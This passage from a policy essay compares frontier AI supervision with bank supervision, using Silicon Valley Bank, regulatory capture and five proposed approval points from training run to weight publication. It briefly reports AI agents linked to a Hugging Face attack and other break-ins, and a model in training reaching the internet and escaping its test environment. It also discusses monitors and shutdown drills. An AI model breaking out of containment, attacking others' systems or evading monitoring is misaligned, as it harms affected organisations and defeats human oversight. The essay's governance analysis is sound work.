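The European Commission has the clearest power to order a stop. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed it to evaluate a general-purpose model, ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, and ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a concrete risk. But recalling a model from the market would not stop a prototype that was never put on the market, like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

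The US government can also act, as its June order on Claude Fable 5 showed. That export-control order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so a similar one could disrupt a developer's internal work as well as its sales. But export controls restrict who may receive a technology, so they are poorly suited to a danger that comes from the model's own behaviour. A developer could comply fully by letting only American staff use the model, and agents running on it could still break into a hospital's computers.

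*Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026), by former Federal Reserve governor Daniel Tarullo, describes how the first federal bank supervisors could do little to a reckless bank except close it. Closure would cut off credit to local businesses, so supervisors often tolerated violations. In 1966 Congress let them order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, and in 1978 it added fines. Supervisors could then respond to a moderate problem with a moderate penalty. The export-control order on Fable 5 resembles the power to close a bank, since in practice it cut off everyone. Officials may hesitate to use such a severe power against a model that thousands of businesses depend on.

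State law in the US offers less. California's SB 53 lets the attorney general seek civil penalties of up to a million dollars per violation, but it doesn't create a regulator that approves models or orders developers to stop training them. In Illinois, the annual audits under SB 315 can reveal that a developer has broken the law, but the activity may have gone on for months by then. A court can order a company to change its conduct, and ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, four months after the Hugging Face attack. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The suit may improve future behaviour, but a lawsuit that starts after the harm is a poor way to prevent something irreversible.

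If Congress passed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, it would only add another threat to block a release. The power to order a stop therefore exists mainly at release, while the broadest access, though limited, belongs to private assessors who work earlier and cannot order a stop. For the 2026 break-ins, a supervisor would have needed both access and that power at the same time. A developer can also delay use of a new model to give someone time to act. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic now makes its researchers wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model. That is longer than the nine days OpenAI took to link its agents to the Hugging Face attack, but much shorter than the weeks that passed before either company found the other break-ins. Anthropic set this interval itself and can shorten it.

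### Silicon Valley Bank, where supervisors had the power

Bank supervisors can fail even when they have inside access and legal authority. Regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March 2023, in what was then the second-largest bank failure in US history. Tarullo studied the official reviews and the supervisors' documents, many of which the Federal Reserve later published.

The bank had quadrupled in size within a few years. Its customers were mostly start-ups and technology companies, and 94 per cent of its deposits were too large for government insurance to cover in full, compared with about 45 per cent across the industry. Uninsured depositors have the most reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The bank had put much of these deposits into long-dated bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. It gave up its protection against rising rates, and it had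 no chief risk officer for most of the year before it failed.

The rules allowed the bank, because of its size, to leave losses on these bonds out of its regulatory capital until it sold them. At the end of 2022, it reported 15 billion dollars of equity, but at market prices its equity was about minus 3 billion. Dangers like this should justify having supervisors, because a bank can obey every rule and still be close to collapse.

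Supervisors recognised part of the problem, but they concentrated on how the bank managed the risk of running short of cash and paid much less attention to how short it might become. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that they took comfort from the bank's purchases of safe government bonds, apparently without realising how little those bonds would fetch if rates rose. In July 2022, the bank failed its own test of whether it could survive 30 days of withdrawals. Supervisors seem to have accepted its argument that the shortfall was only "operational", and took no action. When other results looked bad, the bank changed its models' assumptions instead of its practices. Tarullo can hardly imagine a clearer warning sign, yet supervisors did not respond quickly or firmly.

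The bank declined slowly for months, then collapsed in two days. On 8 March, it announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of 1.8 billion dollars. Depositors withdrew more than 40 billion dollars the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another 100 billion the day after that. By then, supervisors had almost no choice but to close it.

Supervisors met two of the four conditions, because they covered the bank's activity and could have ordered it to change. They partly failed to recognise the danger and largely failed to act in time. Tarullo can't tell how much of the delay came from patient examiners and how much from slow reviews by their superiors. Giving AI supervisors only the power to order a stop would therefore leave the same weaknesses in place. Assessors of AI companies could also easily miss a danger if they confirm that a developer has a system for monitoring its agents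 but don't find out what the agents are doing.

Tarullo cautions against concluding too much from this case, because the banks that supervisors saved go unnoticed and decisions that seemed reasonable at the time look foolish in hindsight. Wider studies suggest that supervision has made banks safer overall, and one found that examiners who visit a bank are more effective than those who don't. Tarullo still doubts that supervision is effective enough to deal with serious weaknesses at banks that obey the rules.

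Banking may also be able to tolerate more failures than AI can. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, the government guaranteed its uninsured deposits and lent to other banks on generous terms, and the crisis was short. No government could similarly undo a pandemic or the copying of a model's weights. A failure rate that is acceptable for bank supervisors, because governments can repair most of the damage, could be far too high for supervisors of frontier AI.

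### Capture

Regulators are captured when they come to serve the industry they oversee. Critics of supervision worry about capture more than almost any other problem, because supervisors spend years among the people they regulate and have wide discretion over what to overlook.

Tarullo stresses that ordinary politics can lead to capture, even without bribery or friendship. When the economy is doing well, people want loans and very few voters want lending cut back. In January 2006, US banking agencies proposed guidance to restrain risky lending on commercial property. Banks and members of Congress from both parties objected, and the legislators told a hearing that September that the guidance would harm growth. More than 500 banks failed in the years that followed, many after heavy losses on commercial property. A recent study using confidential records found that examiners are stricter after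 a crisis and more lenient during a boom.

An AI supervisor would face similar pressure. Customers want the next model, and investors and politicians want their country to lead. Most people who would benefit from stopping a dangerous training run don't know it is happening. Banking crises happen often enough to remind people why they wanted supervisors. But supervisors trying to prevent an irreversible harm might work for years without a disaster that justified their caution, and the first one might be the one they were meant to prevent.

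Private assessors are also vulnerable because they depend on being invited. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor and has the final say over much of what they investigate. thezvi thinks Goodfire's role closely resembles contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than 5 billion dollars. Still, Goodfire reportedly refused, and dependence didn't stop METR and Redwood from reporting embarrassing weaknesses, or Apollo from publicly complaining about its own access. These organisations depend on their reputation for honesty, which gives them some protection, but not against a company that doesn't renew the arrangement.

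Legislators can reduce these risks. Congress made the banking agencies self-funding so that it couldn't threaten their budgets every year, which Tarullo describes as Congress binding itself before the pressure returned. An AI supervisor could be funded the same way, with a legal right to enter companies and staff who move between them. These protections can be undone, and Tarullo expects the trend towards presidential control of the agencies to make supervision laxer. He cites a plan to cut the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff by 30 per cent.

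Checking everything examiners do to keep them honest can also weaken supervision. If agency leaders write detailed procedures to control their staff, examiners learn to follow the procedures and stop using their judgement. Tarullo thinks examiners can then burden banks with pointless demands and still miss the serious risks. The loss of judgement would be worse for AI, where nobody yet knows the right questions to ask.

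Supporters of supervision can fairly reply that a release gate is open to capture as well, since its reviewers face the same politicians and customers. But a captured supervisor only has to do nothing, which is harder to see and easier to excuse than a captured reviewer's signed approval, which investigators can find later. Requiring supervisors to record each serious warning, and the reason for not acting on it, would remove some of that difference.

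### Too much information

Supervisors with inside access can get more material than anyone can read. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, one of the three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, said the analysis they had left to AI agents was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". He also said that researchers lack good ways to understand what many agents are doing together. A supervisor who watched every run at every developer would have far more to read than these investigators did.

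Bank supervisors face the same problem of scale. Between 1999 and 2024, the combined assets of the five largest US bank holding companies more than tripled after inflation, and many of these companies moved into complicated trading, but the number of supervisors did not keep pace. Tarullo tentatively suggests that AI may be the best hope of closing the gap. A supervisor of AI companies, though, might have to rely on a model built by one of the companies under examination, or on a model with the same blind spots as the agents it was checking.

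But to prevent the worst failures so far, someone needed to judge a few facts correctly and have the standing to insist on a pause. A shortage of reading time doesn't explain these failures. An examiner could have listed the danger signs at Silicon Valley Bank on one page, including its growth, its share of uninsured deposits and its vacant chief risk officer post. At OpenAI, staff saw the important alerts on 27 June and 5 July and decided that they could carry on.

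Supervisors can protect themselves by deciding in advance which few facts would worry them most. For a developer's agents, these might be any unplanned connection to the internet, any action that escaped monitoring, and any serious alert that staff closed without stopping the run. The developer would have to report each one within hours, and the supervisor could read everything else selectively. This would work for dangers that resemble earlier ones. A new kind of danger might trigger none of these reports, so supervisors would still need time for open-ended reading and conversation. They lose that time first when they have too few staff.

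## Supervision that includes approval points before irreversible steps

An overstretched supervisor needs to know which moments to focus on first. Some irreversible harms depend on a step that can be identified in advance, such as a company uploading a model's weights. A legislature can require the company to get the supervisor's approval before taking that step. Supporters of these approval points think governments don't have to choose between a release gate and continuing supervision, because a supervisor with the power to delay a launch already serves as a gate.

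### A supervisor who can delay is also a gate

*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes Wills's suggestion that supervisors should be able to "prohibit, delay, order modifications to, or undo" the deployment of a frontier model. According to the essay, supervisors who could not threaten punishment would be only well-informed spectators to a catastrophe. At launch, a supervisor who can prohibit a deployment can do everything that a reviewer at a release gate can.

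The power to undo a release is useless once a model's weights are public. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that an irreversible decision is under control only if somebody can prevent or constrain it before the point of no return. Of the powers Wills lists, only prohibiting, delaying and modifying therefore apply to publishing weights, and all three have to be used before the upload.

A supervisor with the power to prohibit a step must act to stop it, whereas a duty to ask permission blocks the step until the supervisor approves. In the earlier illustration, four conditions that each held 90 per cent of the time gave supervision a success rate of about 66 per cent. An approval point nearly guarantees two of them, because the developer must submit its plan to an official who can refuse it. The official may still fail to recognise the danger or be unwilling to refuse, so the success rate rises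 to about 81 per cent.

An approval requirement covers only the steps on its list, and an agent that breaks out of a test environment does so without requesting approval. The LessWrong essay justifies continuous oversight partly by arguing that nobody can clearly separate AI's dangerous moments from its calm ones. If that were wholly true, any list of approval points would be guesswork. But some harms follow a decision made on a particular day, while others can begin on any day of a training run, so a legislature has reason to want both approval points and continuous oversight.

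Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes how a government could build up to this kind of supervision. It would first require companies to give notice of training runs and share the results of safety tests, and would later gain the power to approve runs and releases. Belfield would tighten other duties in the same way. Companies would at first only describe how they protect their weights from theft, and might later have to meet a set standard. They would also report on their largest data centres, and auditors might later send cryptographic challenges to random chips, since a late answer may mean that a chip is being used for an undeclared run.

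Oversight would continue after release to catch unexpected uses and abilities. A regulator that had spent two years reading notices would know what an ordinary training run looked like before it had to approve one. *Certified Safe* (2024) likewise recommends checkpoints during development. It also recommends a power to order recalls, because a developer may profit from keeping an unsafe model on sale.

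### Five steps, from a training run to published weights

A larger training run creates weights that a thief, or the model itself, may copy. Nobody can test the model before the run, so the developer would have to offer a forecast of its abilities, results from smaller runs, and proof that the training environment is secure. OpenAI gathered similar evidence for itself in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as saying that it would delay its largest planned run while it learned from smaller ones how the models behaved. A supervisor could also approve a run in stages, requiring new results before the developer used more computing power.

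First internal use is the hardest step to identify, because a model can move gradually from experiments into daily work, but changes in its permissions are easier to observe. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) separates research, in which models work in sealed environments without live internet access, from internal deployment, in which employees use them for practical work. During internal deployment, OpenAI says, staff can give a model access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure. An approval point could apply when a model first receives permissions like these, whatever the company calls the change.

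From then on the model might break into another organisation, copy itself elsewhere or interfere with the training of its successor. A supervisor could ask how it behaved in the sealed environment and whether monitors caught misbehaviour that testers had planted, and could also time a shutdown. OpenAI says its new "Control Room" can stop further output from research work within 35 seconds of an order, whereas in July the company took days to find and stop every version of its research prototype. But a check on permissions would not have prevented the 20 September escape at OpenAI, when a model in training reached the internet through an unnoticed configuration error.

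When a developer gives a few customers hosted access, it can cut them off but can't take back what they have learned, such as the location of an unknown flaw in a bank's software. The supervisor would want to know who the customers are, how the developer vetted them, and what happens if somebody hacks one of them. Outsiders have already reached a restricted Anthropic model through breaches at other firms. But limited access also gives institutions time to adapt, and Wills suggests that supervisors could sequence deployments so that those critical to safety do so before a new ability becomes widely available.

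Public hosted access extends the same risk to people nobody has vetted. Here a supervisor could ask how long the safeguards held out against skilled attackers, how quickly the developer noticed a mock campaign run from ordinary accounts, and whether it had rehearsed withdrawing access. Months of limited access would help answer some of these questions.

Publishing a model's weights is the only step that is irreversible in itself. For that decision, evidence from hosted use is less helpful than worst-case tests like those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

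| Step | What nobody can undo afterwards | Evidence a supervisor could ask for | Who could refuse in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger training run | Theft or escape of the new weights | Forecast of abilities, smaller runs, security tests | The developer |
| First internal use | Break-ins, stolen data, escaped copies | Behaviour in sealed tests, monitoring trials, a timed shutdown | The developer |
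| Hosted access for a few | What those customers have learned | Vetting, records of use, customers' own security | The developer, or the US government through export controls |
| Hosted access for all | What unvetted users have learned | Attacks on safeguards, mock campaigns, a rehearsed withdrawal | The developer, the US government through export controls, or the European Commission after launch |
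| Publication of weights | The release itself, and any use of the copies | Worst-case retraining, absolute limits on dangerous abilities | The developer, since a later order would come too late |

Developers currently make almost all the decisions about a model before the public can use it. Approval points would add a supervisor to every row of the last column.

### What companies have tried

Developers staged access to their models several times in 2026, nearly always voluntarily. In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public. Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* explains that in internal tests the model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave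 supervised access to selected companies, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the security firm CrowdStrike, so that they could find and repair weaknesses.

Anthropic consulted the US government's cybersecurity agency and briefed senior officials, but made the decision itself. In response, the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve privately briefed the heads of five large banks on 7 April, but the meeting produced no rules and no written record. Healthcare and energy companies that depend on the same software were not there. An approval point would have required an official to explain in writing why the list of recipients was good enough.

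In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few Glasswing partners. Vetting those partners replaced some of the safeguards. An export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw both models, the one clear case here of a government refusing. Officials then decided who would regain access to Mythos 5 first, in effect improvising an approval point after the launch.

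Anthropic has since promised to give government partners early access to any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, and to provide staff to help test it. This gives officials time to examine the model but no right to block its release. Anthropic also wants the government to write such rules into law and apply them equally to all frontier developers, which would remove the disadvantage of adopting them voluntarily.

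In August, before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI required its strictest security for any work involving the model, and a significant number of workloads stayed paused until they complied. At launch, it limited the most advanced cyber features to a group of testers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already set the rules for these decisions. A model that reaches the High level can't go to customers until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and one that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the result. This works like an approval point if the leaders are willing to decide against their own plans.

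Much of the work may also continue after a release is refused. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it hoped to train the same base model further and use it for later versions, according to a newspaper report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Further training could be a sensible way to fix the model's faults, but a supervisor who could only approve or refuse the launch would have had no say in it.

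On 28 September, the day it announced that decision, OpenAI also proposed a check much earlier in the process. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which nuclear operators already use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of AI ability brings complexity that is hard to foresee.

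A safety case for training is unusual because the developer has to make it before the model is finished. At the start, the developer can say little about the model itself, and has to argue that the environment will contain it, that monitors will notice an escape attempt, and that staff can stop the run. As training proceeds, the developer can revise the argument using evidence from the partly trained model's behaviour. A single approval before the run would miss that evidence.

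By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. These reviews resemble approval points, except that the reviewers work for OpenAI. The company says only that its advisory group and the board committee "may" be involved. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet California's and the EU's rules, covers internal use only "in some cases", when a model might get round oversight.

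### How much delay the points would add

OpenAI admits that its new requirements slow its releases, and a public supervisor would add to the delay. If each of the five steps needed a 30-day review that began only after the developer had finished its own tests, the reviews would delay a model by 150 days, twice the time between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

Supervisors who work alongside the developer's testers can avoid much of this delay. If the developer's tests take 20 days at each step and the review takes 30, a parallel review adds 10 days a step, or 50 in total. Supervisors who already know the company's systems can do this more easily than a launch reviewer who is new to them. The staff would also cost little relative to the size of the industry. According to the LessWrong essay, three to six US companies are at the frontier, and in 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people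 to each of the eight largest bank groups. Teams of that size for six AI companies would need at most 120 people.

Not every change needs a full review. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter controls on AI, proposes automatic approval for applications of a licensed model that don't significantly increase its abilities. Somebody would still have to check the developer's claim that an application meets this condition, at least in a sample of cases.

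The law can also treat steps differently when a supervisor misses a deadline. A developer could go ahead with giving a few vetted customers access, because it can end that access, but would have to wait to publish the weights. Most of the delay would then fall where keeping options open matters most. Supervisors should also review safety research first, since a long queue could hold it back. OpenAI put safety research first in August when it moved its paused work to more secure systems.

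### Officials who defend their own approvals

An official who approved a model's internal use in March has a reason to interpret the evidence favorably in June, because refusing the public launch might look like admitting a mistake. By the time the company wants to publish the weights, the same official may have four earlier approvals to defend. This incentive adds to the ordinary risk of regulatory capture.

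One remedy is to separate the people who gather evidence from those who decide. Examiners could work with the company every day, while officials who had never approved the model ruled on the next step. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the outcome to record objections before each decision. Any later inquiry would judge whether the decision was reasonable on the evidence at the time, so an official could refuse a later step without conceding that an earlier approval was a mistake.

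They think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge, not how many steps were blocked. That seems right, because a supervisor rewarded for refusals could raise its count by blocking harmless models. They also point to stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices reach a level fixed in advance, so nobody has to decide in a panic. A supervisor of AI could commit to refusing to approve any model that had escaped its test environment in the past month until the developer explained how it got out.

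These measures won't remove the problem. Few people are qualified to judge a frontier model, and the officials making the decision would depend on what the examiners chose to tell them. A separate reviewer who first saw the model at launch would be less attached to it but would know less about it.

### Rivals abroad

Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a company pausing alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier while the world becomes no safer. The same applies to a country. This problem is more serious for some of the five steps than for others. If a foreign company will publish an equivalent model a few months later, refusing to publish the weights gains only those months. But an approval point before internal use protects people from that company's own agents. A careless laboratory abroad would add to the danger, but the precaution at home would still be useful.

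Companies can bear some delay. OpenAI's September halt lasted 11 days, and Anthropic has put off pretraining new advanced models, the first and largest stage of their training, by six weeks. Anthropic told reporters that safety incidents were not the reason. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its halt as a reason for common standards. Neither case shows that a company could survive a six-month refusal while its rivals carried on.

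A government can also influence companies outside its borders. Oxford Martin School's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* describes a possible "London Effect", in which well-designed British rules shape the behaviour of foreign developers. This is plausible when developers offer hosted access to their models, because they want British customers. A foreign laboratory that used a model only in-house, or uploaded its weights from another country, would have less reason to comply.

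Belfield would use access to computer chips as leverage. The most advanced chips come from very few suppliers, so exporting countries could refuse to sell them to any state without a certified system for regulating frontier AI. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would set standards and carry out inspections. He concedes that such institutions might take years or decades to build, and his plan depends on frontier training continuing to need enormous numbers of chips. Rivals do sometimes accept inspection, as in 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites.

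### Where to set the thresholds

An approval point needs a rule for which models it covers, and lawmakers could easily choose the wrong one. ControlAI would require a licence for training runs above 10^25 calculations. Belfield describes a common threshold of 10^26, which governments would raise over time. GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 calculations to train, so only the lower threshold would have covered it.

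The computing power used to train a model is also an imperfect measure of its danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in a Carnegie Endowment essay that the model is the wrong thing to regulate, because abilities and risks increasingly come from the software around it and the computing power used to run it. A developer could stay below the threshold in training and add the missing abilities afterwards.

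Many people would prefer to regulate abilities directly. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asks Congress on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory rules based on what models can do. Such rules suit release decisions but come too late for a training run, since developers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits that none of them will cross until people can monitor AI behaviour well enough, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text, which developers could track during training. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for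 shared safety standards along these lines. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit.

Pachocki acknowledges that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains that come from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own scores, but they come from internal code that outsiders cannot check. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do. Without an outside supervisor, each company would measure its own progress towards the limits, with an interest in not reaching them.

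No single measure can set the approval threshold for every step. Training runs can require approval above a set amount of computing power, because a developer knows that amount in advance. For internal use, the threshold can depend on the system's permissions, and for hosted access and publication, on its tested abilities. The numbers will need frequent correction, since *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on managing these risks. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes broad requirements, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure, from specific ones. A legislature could put the five steps and the broad requirement in the statute and let supervisors set the numbers. Supervisors could then correct a bad threshold within weeks, but companies that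 wanted a looser one could focus their lobbying on them.
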